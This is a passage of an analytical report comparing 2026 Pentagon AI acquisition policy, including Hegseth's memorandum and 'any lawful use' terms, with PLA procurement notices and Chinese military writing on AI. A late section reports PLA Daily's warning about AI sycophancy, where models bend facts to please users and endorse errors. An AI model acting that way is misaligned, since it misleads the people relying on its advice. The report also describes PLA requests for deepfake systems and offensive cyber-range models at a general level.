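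Another order requires program managers to buy systems with modular designs and published interfaces, so that a different company can replace a component without the original contractor's help. In the bargaining example, this would instead weaken the supplier's position, because replacing the supplier would take less time.

Hegseth created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" under Michael's office, with authority to waive any requirement not in a statute. He told officials to approach trade-offs between risks "as if we were at war". He also told them to eliminate "blockers" to a list of things that includes testing and evaluation. The list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which seems to put testing among the things that inhibit fielding, although the literal instruction is to remove whatever slows testing down.

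Hegseth put the order on "any lawful use" under a heading that calls for "hard-nosed realism" in place of "utopian idealism". In that section he rejected models with ideological "tuning" and wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". In *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, the law firm Holland & Knight warned contractors that such terms would create tension with the safety guardrails and acceptable-use policies common in commercial AI, and that some companies might have to consider separate products for the Pentagon.

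### What remains of the older rules

The Pentagon already had its own rules for AI. In 2020 it adopted five ethical principles, which say its AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Governable" means, among other things, that people can switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. In 2022 Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks signed a strategy for putting the principles into practice. Courtney (2026) notes in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* that Hicks called responsible AI a "force multiplier" and rejected the idea that it could be achieved through a single ethical review before a system is bought or fielded.

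The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, which covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, in 2012 and revised it in 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires realistic and rigorous testing, clear controls, and training for the people who use the weapon. It doesn't require a human to approve every shot, and it wasn't written for decision-support systems such as Maven, which do not fire weapons.

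Hegseth revoked neither the principles nor the directive, but he ordered the AI office to bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with the memorandum, which could change a lot or very little. In April 2026, Courtney still treated the ethical principles as current and recommended that purchasing staff learn them. He also cited the Pentagon's manual on testing AI systems as a current requirement. The older rules therefore seem to have formally stayed in force for at least the first few months after the memorandum.

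The weakness of the principles and Directive 3000.09 is that the Pentagon wrote them and can rewrite them. Neither is a statute, so on a plain reading the Barrier Removal Board could waive parts of them, although nothing public shows that it has. This matters more when a company signs an "any lawful use" clause and counts on the directive to keep its model out of poorly tested weapons.

The board cannot waive an act of Congress. Three weeks before the memorandum, Trump signed the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, which requires a department-wide policy on AI security within 180 days. It also requires a team to assess AI models by June 2026. That team must write standards for performance, testing, security and ethical use. Courtney points out that the team's framework isn't due until June 2027, long after the seven projects' first deadlines.

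### How far the Pentagon carried out the orders

GenAI.mil, the most visible success, was already spreading fast before Hegseth signed the memorandum. GovCIO Media reported that the platform had passed 800,000 users by January 9, the day he signed it. His orders may have contributed to its later growth to about 1.7 million.

The Pentagon's approval process was an obstacle to the 30-day rule. Before software may run on a military network, officials must grant it an "authority to operate". Courtney, a Navy lieutenant who presented his paper at a Naval Postgraduate School symposium, found that this routinely takes three to six months or longer in all three services he studied. In the Army, approval for the office network does not carry over to equipment in the field. The Barrier Removal Board can help with a particular delay only after it has arisen, and it gives the services no standing reason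 to accept one another's approvals.

His example is software that predicts when aircraft engines need maintenance. If the Air Force had certified it and the Navy wanted to adapt it for ships' turbines, the Navy's testers would start from scratch and would not even have to read the Air Force's results. The Air Force has the most structured guide to buying AI, but it is informal and program offices follow it inconsistently. Purchasing staff across the department have no common vocabulary or training. Courtney says leaders demand wartime speed from a workforce that "operates at a peacetime tempo".

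The paper compares written procedures with written orders, and Courtney did not count how many models the process delayed. It also dates from April, before several of the deadlines had passed. Later events are mostly consistent with it. Grok and ChatGPT did not reach GenAI.mil until August 31, though adding new suppliers is harder than updating a model already in place.

The government took most of 2026 to set its rules for AI contracts. Early in the year, the Pentagon pressed its AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" terms, which set off the dispute with Anthropic. On October 23, the Pentagon's contracting-policy office was still telling acquisition leaders how to apply Trump's directives on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality," according to Harper's *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (2026). Civilian agencies were on a similar schedule. The General Services Administration,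 which buys for much of the government, issued AI contract rules for immediate use on October 1, ahead of formal rulemaking, according to Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026).

Senior officials could pursue new terms with a handful of companies within weeks, but orders moved much more slowly when thousands of contracting officers, testers and network managers had to carry them out. If that pattern holds, the memorandum affected the companies' limits first and the speed of military integration later, and the later effect is harder to see.

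### The case for speed and the critics' reply

Officials have a better argument for buying AI quickly than the slogan "speed wins". AI models improve so quickly that a six-month wait for approval can leave soldiers with a product its maker has already replaced. The older model isn't necessarily safer, since newer versions often fix known faults. And much of the delay doesn't improve safety, as when the Navy repeats tests the Air Force has already done. Hegseth also wanted troops to try systems and report problems "within days not years", which could reveal faults that laboratory tests miss. Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Indo-Pacific and would lead them in a war over Taiwan, told a conference in December 2025 that AI tools can "achieve decision superiority", according to GovCIO Media. If he is right, delay could get people killed in such a war.

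Courtney accepts this case and even endorses Hegseth's sentence about imperfect alignment. He still warns that "speed without structure produces chaos, not advantage". His alternative is to match the checks to the danger:

- Low-risk office software would get an automated review within 72 hours.
- Tools for intelligence analysis or logistics would get a 15-day review that builds on another service's certification.
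- Autonomous weapons and targeting systems would go through the full testing process.

He also wants every program to test how its AI holds up against deliberate attack. Neither the memorandum nor the authorization act makes this part of operational testing. Without it, he thinks, the Pentagon could field systems that work well until an enemy tries to fool them. His proposal would give officials most of the speed they want for ordinary software without general permission to waive rules, and they would seem to lose little by it.

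Critics reply that officials are using a race nobody can measure to close off debate. The memorandum gives them some support. Hegseth ordered metrics for deployment speed, cycle time, usage and effect on missions, all of which track the Pentagon's own activity, so an official could meet every target without learning whether China was ahead or making progress. Annett and Giordano, both of the National Defense University, made a milder version of the complaint about debate, arguing that the pressure to adopt AI quickly can reduce an institution's tolerance for "deep evaluation, debate, and recalibration".

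The critics overstate the first half, because the 2025 plan did order a comparison with rivals. But a secret comparison can't settle a public argument, and Hegseth didn't cite one. On the second half, Annett and Giordano describe a tendency but don't identify any cancelled test or suppressed objection. They also favor integrating AI into the military, with clearer rules about who is responsible for decisions. The instruction to settle trade-offs as if the country were at war is more direct evidence, because it prescribes the outcome of an argument before officials have had it.

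### Cause or justification

Fear of China may have caused these policies, or officials may have wanted them for other reasons and found that citing China helped win support. A strategy paper would probably read much the same in either case. The historical evidence is limited and mixed.

Courtney says American military AI policy began as a response to China's national AI plan, published in July 2017. But Robert Work had launched Project Maven that April, so at least the first step was not a reaction to the plan, though American officials were already worried about Chinese technology in general.

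Estimates of America's position changed from unprepared in 2021 to a head start in 2024 and a lead in 2026, but the recommendation each time was to adopt AI faster. This would be expected if China were mainly a justification, but also if officials sincerely feared losing a narrow lead. A paper that cited a comfortable lead as evidence that the Pentagon had time for longer tests would strongly suggest that the estimates shape the policy, but none of these papers does so.

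The strategy papers differ much more on safety than on rivals. The Pentagon's 2018 strategy, issued under Trump, named China and promised research on safety. Fear of China alone therefore doesn't explain why the 2026 memorandum, also issued under Trump, expresses such impatience with precautions. That fear may have grown in between, particularly after Chinese language models improved in 2024, but the administration's dislike of rules it associated with Biden had grown too.

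In the memorandum, Hegseth cited the race to justify faster deployment in general, but he justified the 30-day rule by how quickly frontier models are improving. The order that bears most directly on companies' safety terms is the one requiring the "any lawful use" clause. In that paragraph he mentioned no rival, and gave as his reasons ideology and the need to keep every lawful use open. He may still have had the race in mind throughout, since the whole document is about winning one.

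## What China's military tries to buy

Chinese purchase notices contain more evidence about China than the American strategy papers, which contain little. The PLA's procurement website posts around 25,000 notices a day, according to Cheung and Lau (2025) in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, and a small share of them concern AI. In a request, a military unit describes something it wants and invites bids. An award notice names the winner and usually the price. Neither records whether the product arrived, worked or went into service.

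Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) have studied both kinds for 2023 and 2024. Others have since looked for notices that mention particular language models, such as DeepSeek's.

### Who wins the contracts

McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, analyzed 2,857 award notices related to AI. They searched for Chinese keywords and separately used OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini to classify whether each notice fit their definition. A person decided when the two methods disagreed. Their broad definition covers software that may involve AI, hardware that may run it, and the collection, processing or labeling of data, so drones and virtual-reality trainers can count. The dataset includes some purchases that many people wouldn't call AI, and it leaves out everything secret. The researchers think the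 missing secret purchases are the larger problem, and that their figures almost certainly understate what the PLA buys.

The sums in these notices are small. The 2,090 notices that give a value total $535.5 million over two years, or about $256,000 each, while China's military budget is several hundred billion dollars a year. The Pentagon's awards to just four frontier companies in July 2025 had a combined ceiling of $800 million. This doesn't show that the United States spends more, because the Pentagon may spend less than the ceiling and the PLA's secret contracts may be much bigger than its public ones. The notices also don't show that China is spending heavily on military AI, so that claim needs other evidence.

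Awards became more frequent. McFaul and colleagues counted 1,039 from May to December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024. They give the increase as 16%, but their counts imply 20%, perhaps because they divided by the later count, which gives 16.8%. They couldn't compare whole years because a set of contracts from January to April 2023 is missing. The value of the awards rose by 12.5%, from $162.8 million to $183.2 million, but I'd put little weight on that because a few big contracts can evidently change the total a lot. The other 569 notices, all from the first four months of either year, were worth $189.5 million, more than the awards in either of the longer periods.

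In all, 1,560 organizations won at least one contract. The study looks closely at the 338 that won two or more, after crediting subsidiaries' contracts to their parent organizations:

| Type of supplier | Repeat winners | Total value | Average contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned firms | 40 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Universities and research institutes | 55 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |
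| Firms that declare no state ownership | 243 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |

Firms without declared state ownership made up nearly three-quarters of the repeat winners. They won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups, but only about a quarter of the money. State-owned firms won more than 60%. The share of the money recorded for universities and institutes is probably too low, because 36% of their notices list no contract value, compared with just over 20% for the firms.

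Eleven of the top fifteen contract winners were state-owned firms or research institutions with ties to the defense sector. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and its affiliates won 92 contracts, and China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned maker of military electronics, won 90. One of the group's institutes, in Nanjing, won a $5.1 million contract for a big-data system, about thirty times the average contract of a firm without declared state ownership.

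The researchers relied on what the 243 firms disclose about themselves, and they expect that many have indirect or hidden ties to the state, so not all of them should be called private. The most successful, iFlytek Digital, won 20 contracts, including one for speech translation and one for a decision-support system. It belonged to the speech-recognition company iFlytek until 2021, when a group of iFlytek executives took it over. Another firm, the drone maker Sichuan Tengden, received large investments from two provincial-level governments, and its founder had been a deputy director of a state aircraft design institute.

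### Military-civil fusion in practice

Chinese leaders have tried to connect the civilian economy and the military since 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged military firms to make civilian goods. Hu Jintao introduced military-civil fusion in 2007, and Xi Jinping has expanded it. The policy is partly meant to make it easier for civilian companies to compete for military contracts. Historically, only the state's defense firms could compete for contracts for most major weapons.

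The award notices are some of the best evidence that organizations outside the traditional defense industry now win military contracts. Of the 243 firms without declared state ownership, two-thirds were founded after 2010. 208 have less than $10 million in registered capital, the amount that shareholders have committed to invest, which makes them tiny by the defense industry's standards. Universities with no prominent military ties also win contracts. East China Normal University, which the Australian Strategic Policy Institute rates as a low security risk, won five, including one for software that helps unmanned vehicles perceive their surroundings.

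Sichuan Tengden sold the PLA Rocket Force the TB-001, a medium-sized combat drone that has flown reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan. McFaul and colleagues describe the sale as one of the first known cases of a firm outside the state sector supplying a complete military system. It is also a rare case where outsiders know the product entered service, because an aircraft is much easier to see than software in a command post.

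The evidence that small firms compete on equal terms is weaker. All three types of supplier won between 61% and 63% of the contracts they bid on, which the study cites as evidence against the idea that state-owned firms face little competition. But a notice lists at most the three best bids, so many losing bids are missing from the data. The sample of 338 organizations also includes only those that won at least twice, which raises every group's success rate. A small company that often wins $170,000 software contracts may still have no chance of winning a missile contract.

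The notices also do not show that military-civil fusion caused the change, and McFaul and colleagues say it is unclear whether it did. China's civilian technology industry grew enormously in the same years, so the PLA might have turned to it anyway. The American claim that the policy gives the PLA access to civilian AI looks right, at least for small projects. The stronger claim that it lets the PLA absorb civilian breakthroughs quickly would need evidence about what happens after delivery.

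### What the units ask for

The companion study, *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), examines more than 9,000 requests that the PLA published in the same two years. GPT-4.1-mini translated the requests, and the researchers read a large subset themselves, checking the Chinese text as they read. The study concentrates on command, intelligence, communications, cyber operations and targeting, and mostly leaves robots, autonomous vehicles and chips for later papers.

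The study does not count requests by task, because many were vague or covered several tasks at once. It can therefore show how wide the PLA's interests are, but not what share of its effort goes to any of them. Readers can't easily check the findings, because the requests are no longer online and the study omits citations to individual documents due to their sensitivity.

Comparing the 9,000 requests with the 2,857 awards doesn't show what share of requests led to a contract. The requests include early statements of intent and calls for price quotes as well as full tenders, so one project could appear more than once, and the researchers didn't match requests to awards.

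Many units wanted decision-support systems like Maven. Some asked for software that would combine news, social media and business data to predict social unrest or political tension. Others wanted systems for combat, such as one to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles, and software that automatically links intelligence from several sources to a target's location. Probasco and colleagues think such systems appeal to the PLA partly because it distrusts its own officers' judgment.

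Units repeatedly asked for help finding ships and submarines. They wanted software to combine data from different sensors and track surface ships, to recognize submarines from sonar recordings, and to help torpedoes home in on their targets. They also wanted models of underwater noise, salinity and temperature. Temperature affects how well sonar works, and a navy has to know what the sea normally sounds like before it can notice a submarine. American submarines are harder to detect than Chinese ones and could matter a great deal in a war over Taiwan. The same ocean data can help scientists follow migrating fish, and the researchers assumed a military purpose mainly because the PLA was the customer.

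The PLA was unusually frank in its requests for deepfakes (fabricated video, images or audio of people). One unit wanted an "intelligent deepfake system" that could replace faces in videos and generate scenes with sound, with a searchable library of material in at least ten languages. Another request was for portable deepfake equipment for use in Tibet. The PLA also wanted to detect other people's deepfakes, and one unit specified four detection models and three test datasets.

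Some requests that look alarming in translation may be harmless. In the requests about space, the word for "target" can also mean any object that a sensor picks up, and an "algorithm" for following a satellite may be ordinary orbital mechanics with no AI. Many of the cybersecurity requests didn't mention AI. Probasco and colleagues included requests when in doubt, so their survey probably overstates the PLA's interest in AI for space and cybersecurity.

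Much of the buying is mundane. Units asked for forecasts of tides and fog, translations of English documents, license-plate readers, and phone-scanning tools that could reveal whether someone had been gambling. One security system was to have more than 1,000 cameras, more than 250 drones and more than 130 pairs of translation glasses. The requirements for base security were very similar across requests, which may mean that units were separately buying much the same system.

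### Small budgets and short deadlines

Most of the requests had fairly small budgets, and the work was often due three to six months after the contract was signed. None was for a major weapon. Probasco and colleagues conclude that many were for prototypes or trials, and that the PLA may not expect much from any one of them. This is a sensible way to explore a new technology, because a failed project costs little and ends soon. It also means a request for a system to direct 80 aircraft is poor evidence that the PLA will have one.

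These deadlines are for finishing the project, so they can't be compared with the months that American military software waits for network approval. The notices don't show how long the PLA then takes to test the product, approve it and train people to use it. If those steps are slow, soldiers could wait years to use a product that a contractor delivered in four months.

Some of the rules also make it harder to move quickly. Many requests, though not all, exclude companies that have operated for less than three years. This shuts out the kind of startup that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit tries to attract. DeepSeek was founded in 2023, yet units were already asking for its models. An older company can bid for a contract with this restriction and build its product on a newer company's model.

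### DeepSeek in the tenders

DeepSeek became famous when it released R1 in early 2025. By October, Cheung and Lau had found dozens of PLA procurement documents from the previous six months that explicitly asked for tools based on its models. They admit this is a small number for a website with so much traffic. Private companies won most of the contracts.

One of the biggest contracts went to Shanxi 100 Trust, a privately owned company from a coal-mining region. The company is allowed to work on classified projects and sells computers based mainly on processors and AI chips from the Chinese company Huawei. It advertises that the computers' core components are made in China. Its defense contracts, worth tens of millions of renminbi (several million dollars), are all for hardware. Cheung and Lau infer that traditional suppliers can't meet the PLA's demand, but 100 Trust may have won because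 it was cheaper or quicker. Its win isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

One paper's summary describes the PLA as "adopting" DeepSeek, while its conclusion calls that adoption "nascent". "Nascent" fits the evidence better. Military researchers have published enthusiastic articles about the models, but also warnings about unstable outputs and small test samples. The clearest example of actual use comes from the state-owned institute that designed the J-15 and J-35 fighter jets, where a senior engineer said his team was using DeepSeek in its research. Chinese police use it mostly for drafting documents and other basic tasks, which resembles much of the activity on GenAI.mil.

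In December 2025, a group of Republican committee chairmen asked the Pentagon to put DeepSeek on its list of Chinese military companies. They relied on a senior State Department official who had told Reuters that DeepSeek "has willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence services (House Homeland Security Committee, 2025). The official cited DeepSeek's appearance in more than 150 procurement records "for the PLA and other entities".

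These records are good evidence that Chinese agencies want DeepSeek's models, but not that DeepSeek is helping them. Its main models are open-weight, so a contractor can download one and install it on a military computer without paying or telling the company. The phrase "other entities" also makes it unclear how many of the 150 records came from the PLA. The State Department may well have other evidence of willing support, such as intelligence it can't publish.

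### The House report of November 2026

The most recent notices come from an investigation by two House committees into how American companies build Chinese open-weight models into their products. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) gives Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which owns the coding platform Cursor, as examples. The roughly 50-page report draws on hearings, classified briefings and agency advisories, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). None of the report's five main findings is primarily about the PLA.

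The committees did examine Chinese military purchasing records, though. The fullest news account, IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), describes these:

| Date of notice | What the PLA wanted | Models named |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A model to run, and adapt, on a military office network | Zhipu's GLM |
| January 2026 | Servers for an "intelligent command information system" | Qwen and DeepSeek |
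| May 2026 | Models for writing software and building AI agents on a network with no internet access | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax |
| July 2, 2026 | Help with medical records and clinical decisions | DeepSeek or Qwen |
| July 10, 2026 | A model for a cyber range, where personnel practice on computer systems | DeepSeek |

The technology giant Alibaba makes Qwen and the startup Moonshot AI makes Kimi, while Zhipu and MiniMax are themselves AI companies. The notices go back to before R1, so the PLA was interested in commercial language models before DeepSeek made them popular. Five notices are too few to establish a trend, but the uses they describe range from medical paperwork to command.

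The cyber range is the most worrying item. The PLA wanted the model to support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". A cyber range is for training, and personnel who practice attacks may also be learning to defend against them. The committees identified no live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek. But a model that can break into a practice network can probably break into some real ones, so moving from training to use is easier in cyber operations than with most weapons.

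In an annex, the committees separately alleged that people associated with the 1st Bureau of the PLA's Cyberspace Force had visited Zhipu's headquarters in Beijing several times, most recently in August 2026. The bureau's work is understood to include signals intelligence, cyber espionage and electronic warfare. The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the bureau and the company. According to IANS, the committees did not say what the visitors discussed.

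Personal contact is better evidence of a company's cooperation than a tender that mentions its model, because a model can be downloaded without visiting the company. But the visitors could have been customers, investigators or guests at a demonstration, and the public annex is less than a page long. The public evidence therefore gives only some support to the suspicion that Zhipu cooperated. The House Homeland Security Committee also lists a classified annex in the table of contents, and the evidence there may be stronger.

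### What Americans conclude from the records

American analysts and politicians use these records to support various policies. Some of the policies make sense if the PLA merely wants a technology, while others depend on whether the PLA already has it.

Probasco and colleagues recommend talks with China about the responsible use of decision-support systems, since relying on them too much could lead either side to misjudge the other in a crisis. The requests are enough to justify such talks, because it is better to start before the systems are in service. They also oppose looser controls on exports of advanced American AI chips. Some of the requests bear directly on this, since they are for chips designed by Nvidia and AMD, or for language models trained on American hardware. The study doesn't give quantities, so it can't show how much the controls slow the PLA.

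Probasco and colleagues argue less convincingly that China's short timelines should reinforce reform of the Pentagon's purchasing. A deadline in a request shows how quickly the buyer hopes to get something, and American offices have set similar deadlines since Project Maven began. The Pentagon's slow approvals are worth fixing whether or not the PLA is fast. Probasco and colleagues also call for "responsible AI adoption", and they don't suggest that the United States should test less or override its suppliers' usage policies.

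The United States has restricted trade with many of China's large defense firms, but most of the newer companies and universities in the dataset of award notices face no American sanctions. It would be hard to keep sanctions up to date for hundreds of small suppliers, some of which could presumably re-register under another name. McFaul and colleagues want restrictions to be based on evidence about particular organizations. They warn that blanket limits on research with Chinese universities could damage American science.

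The House chairmen want to go further by keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure, and by creating a standard that would let buyers find out which model a product uses. The case for these measures rests mainly on the risks to American users and depends little on whether the PLA has bought language models.

In a letter published by the House Select Committee on China, its chair, John Moolenaar, argued for strict chip controls partly on the grounds that DeepSeek is "now integrated into People's Liberation Army (PLA) systems". He called for rigorous enforcement of the rule on exports of Nvidia's H200 chip, even if this stopped sales to China altogether. The public notices show that units wanted to integrate DeepSeek and hired companies to do it, but not that the companies finished the work or did it well. Fear of China's military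 AI often grows this way, as policy letters describe what the PLA has requested as something it already has.

### Two ways to rely on private firms

The PLA, like the Pentagon, gets its language models from commercial companies. Some of its requests are for tools that the state's defense firms have historically struggled to develop. So the fourth claim in the race argument, that only private companies can supply the best models, seems roughly true in China too.

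The fifth claim, that the government must therefore accept dependence on those companies, doesn't follow, and the Chinese notices help to show why. When a PLA unit runs an open-weight model on its own isolated network, the developer can't switch the model off, see what the unit does with it or enforce a usage policy. The May 2026 notice named four model families, and the medical notice allowed either of two. A developer whose model is already on the customer's computers, alongside three rivals, is easy to replace and so has little bargaining power. The Pentagon, by contrast, had only Claude on its classified networks in early 2026.

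The contrast may be less sharp in practice. A notice that names four models doesn't prove that a unit has all four working, and switching between them would still take testing and new software. The PLA also needs the developers to keep releasing new models, and it may count on the government to make sure they do. Leading Chinese developers can't easily refuse the state, since the House Homeland Security Committee reports that they are making heavy losses and rely on state investment funds and subsidized computing power.

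Hardware is the PLA's more serious weakness. It can copy a model for almost nothing, but it has to buy chips, and some of those it wants are American. Huawei's chips reduce that dependence, though they are less advanced than the best foreign chips. By the definition used here, the PLA seems to depend less than the Pentagon on any one model developer, but more on chips it may not be able to get.

The Pentagon could copy part of this arrangement by running open-weight models on its own classified networks. That would protect it from a supplier that withdrew or imposed conditions, but it would give up whatever advantage the best closed models have. Hegseth's demand for new models within 30 days of release is another reason against it. The choice of American models is also limited. The House Homeland Security Committee found that the United States lacks an open-weight model that can compete with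 Chinese ones on price and performance.

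## What China's military and leaders write about AI

The purchase notices record what PLA units want to buy, and articles by Chinese officers and military researchers explain why. Some of the articles also criticize the PLA's data, training and equipment more bluntly than a tender would. Most appear in publications that the party or the military controls, so they show which hopes and worries the PLA allows into print.

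### What the PLA expects from AI

In 2020 Xi Jinping described the modernization of the PLA as three steps. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) explains that mechanization supplies modern weapons in quantity, informatization connects them and collects their data, and intelligentization uses AI to manage the data and automate some of the weapons. Chinese officers often call the third step a chance to "overtake on the curve", as a car might pass a rival on a bend.

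*Codifying intelligentized warfare* (Mayer, 2025) traces the change in doctrine to the 2020 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, a book from China's National Defense University that describes intelligentized warfare as the main form of future conflict. But *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) reported that the PLA had published no official guidance on how it would fight such a war, and Bresnick thinks the PLA's definitions are vague on purpose. So what outsiders call Chinese doctrine on AI consists largely of arguments published by officers and academics.

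Most of these authors want speed, and they often write about the kill chain, the steps from finding a target to hitting it. In 2025, two authors from an air defense brigade in the Eastern Theater Command, which faces Taiwan, proposed that commanders stop assigning weapons to targets in advance. Software would instead publish a live list of targets, compare the available weapons and assign each strike, much as a ride-hailing app assigns drivers.

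PLA theorists also want to break the enemy's command system. In what they call systems warfare, two networks of sensors, communications, command posts and weapons compete, and the better network wins. The Pentagon's reports to Congress describe a Chinese concept called multi-domain precision warfare, in which AI helps find weak points in the American network so that several services can strike them together. Chinese authors know that the PLA has weak points too. Wang and colleagues cite two professors at the PLA's Army Engineering University who worry that an enemy could attack the computing centers and power plants that support Chinese AI.

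AI might also help weak officers. The PLA has long complained of "five incapables", meaning some officers struggle to judge a situation, understand their superiors' intent, make operational decisions, deploy forces and handle surprises. Wang and colleagues think more advanced AI could be an attractive remedy. Nouwens, in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, sees AI-enabled command as a possible way to overcome disloyalty as well. The idea that AI could make up for weak officers comes mostly from foreign analysts.

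### Xi's instructions and the articles of August 2026

On July 30, 2026, Xi led a Politburo study session on military modernization. According to Xinhua's *Xi Focus* (2026), he called for more military use of unmanned and intelligent technology and for work on the PLA's information network, to "gradually establish an intelligent military system". He also wanted "rigorous combat-oriented test and evaluation", and he demanded the party's absolute leadership over the armed forces, a continued fight against corruption and better supervision of major projects.

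Xi's published remarks are very different from Hegseth's memorandum of that January, which set a 30-day rule for new models. In them, Xi names no rival and sets no deadline for AI, although he repeats the PLA's general goals for 2027. This doesn't establish that China is more careful, because Xinhua published only a summary of his speech, and any detailed orders would be secret.

Two articles in *China Military Science*, a leading defense journal, were more specific. *Китайські військові підтверджують провідну роль штучного інтелекту у майбутніх війнах* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report from August, describes them, starting with the one by Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, who heads the Army Engineering University. Zhu wrote that the PLA must gather huge amounts of combat data, use algorithms to produce the best plans and use AI to automate decisions in real time. He expected psychological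 and other "cognitive" warfare to be at the core of advanced combat power, and he thought China could gain fairly large strategic advantages from fairly small investments.

In the other article, researchers from Zhu's university and the National University of Defense Technology proposed using algorithms to help commanders process information and develop plans. That leaves the commander in charge, while Zhu's proposal might not. But Zhu's wording has been translated, and "automating decisions" could mean anything from choosing a radio frequency to choosing a target.

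### Who decides, according to PLA Daily

PLA Daily is the newspaper of the Central Military Commission, the party body that commands the armed forces. The largest study of its coverage of AI is *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, by the political scientist Lim (2026). He collected more than 145,000 articles from January 2018 to June 2026, searched their full text for Chinese terms about AI, command and party control, and kept the roughly 57,000 that matched. He then used combinations of keywords and nearby phrases to identify themes. He counted an article as affirming the commander's authority if it explicitly gave a human the final decision, or responsibility for it, in phrases such as "the commander decides" or "human-in-the-loop".

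| Articles in PLA Daily | 2018 | 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention AI, intelligentization or unmanned systems | 967 | 2,513 | 2.6 times |
| Affirm the human commander's final authority over AI | 45 | 153 | 3.4 times |
| Link AI to the quality or management of data | 9 | 77 | 8.6 times |

Lim concludes that enthusiasm for AI hasn't displaced the message about human command. The counts support that, but they don't show that the newspaper has become much more insistent on it. Articles affirming the commander's authority rose from 45 to 153, but articles about AI in command roughly tripled over the same years, so most of the rise comes from growing interest in the subject. As a share of all the AI articles, those affirming the commander's authority went from 4.7% to 6.1%.

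The newspaper's usual reason is that only a human can bear responsibility for a war. On New Year's Eve 2024 it added that AI's responses often lack originality and that AI "must remain a tool guided by human judgment", according to The Star's *China's military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025). In Lim's data, operational arguments outnumber arguments about party control by more than 20 to one, even though a party newspaper might be expected to defend commanders as representatives of the party. Lim warns against making too much of this ratio, because a professional argument can also serve a political purpose.

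He is just as careful about the newspaper itself, which prints nothing without official permission and so can't reveal what officers privately believe. It can show what the institution has repeatedly authorized and declined to revise. He likewise treats omissions as evidence of what the institution is willing to say, not of what it has failed to notice. His keyword counts measure how often a phrase or theme appears and don't capture what each article argues.

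*把握作战体系智能化演进特征* (roughly, "Understanding how combat systems become intelligent"), a China Military Online article that PLA Daily carried on November 12, 2026, describes humans as the final arbiters and calls for human checkpoints in the chain of decisions. It also predicts that humans will move from approving each step to supervising, and perhaps eventually out of the loop altogether. Commanders would write the rules beforehand, and a mass of "micro decision centers" would act on them. The article is in a way a defense of human command, and a keyword search could well count it as one, but a commander can keep the final authority while software makes nearly all the decisions.

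### The purge of senior commanders

Lim's larger argument is about the officers whose judgment the newspaper praises. On January 24, 2026, China's defense ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of its Joint Staff Department. They were the last two men at the top of the PLA with substantial operational experience. By August the seven-member commission was down to Xi and Zhang Shengmin, who had spent his career in discipline inspection. Lim also cites an estimate that barely a fifth of the PLA's key leadership posts had permanent occupants. The party's Central Committee has since held a plenary session, which can fill seats on the commission, so the membership may have changed.

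Lim thinks Xi removed commanders because he distrusted them and hopes AI will make up for the loss. Analysts who studied the PLA's purchase requests had already suggested that China's leaders want decision-support systems to compensate for a "weak and inexperienced" officer corps. Lim expects the plan to have problems because the PLA's own newspaper insists that machines can't take over a commander's role, and because the purges may spoil the data.

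An officer who has watched his superiors disappear may report that his unit is readier than it is. A decision-support system that draws on readiness reports, supply figures and personnel records will then base its advice on the false report, and that advice will look objective. The problem is much smaller for systems trained mainly on sensor data, such as those that recognize targets or track submarines.

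PLA Daily often discusses bad data. Lim found about 340 articles that connect AI with training data or data quality, some of them technically sophisticated. The newspaper also prints 50 to 70 articles a year that use terms for false or concealed reporting, and its mentions of "data fabrication" rose from six in all of 2025 to 24 in the first half of 2026. But Lim found no article saying that fear of the purges could lead officers to falsify the data that military AI will use. He says open sources can't show whether nobody can print that or the PLA hasn't seen the connection. The leadership does know about false reporting in general, since disciplinary regulations from the end of 2025 warn against "fabricated training results".

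In June 2026 PLA Daily warned about AI sycophancy, the tendency of models to bend facts to suit their users and even endorse blatant errors, according to Liu's *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*. The newspaper can discuss that risk, but apparently not the related risk that a purge may teach officers to give the models pleasing rather than accurate information.

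The argument about data is stronger than the one about Xi's motives. Xi was urging the PLA to speed up intelligentization in 2017, long before he removed these commanders, so the purges can't explain why the effort began. In his published July remarks, he said nothing about replacing officers with software. The purges may still have made AI more attractive to him, but that is a guess.

Even the data argument only describes how harm could occur, and Lim gives no example of a Chinese system that has been harmed this way. A purge could also improve reporting if it removed officers who had faked their results. *以习近平同志为核心的党中央引领全军书写强军新篇章* (梅, 金 and 费, 2026) claims that political rectification has checked corruption in the PLA and reversed a decline in its political culture, but reporters for the official media could hardly have written anything else. Nobody outside the PLA can currently measure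 whether fear has made its reports more or less honest.

### What Chinese experts say is wrong

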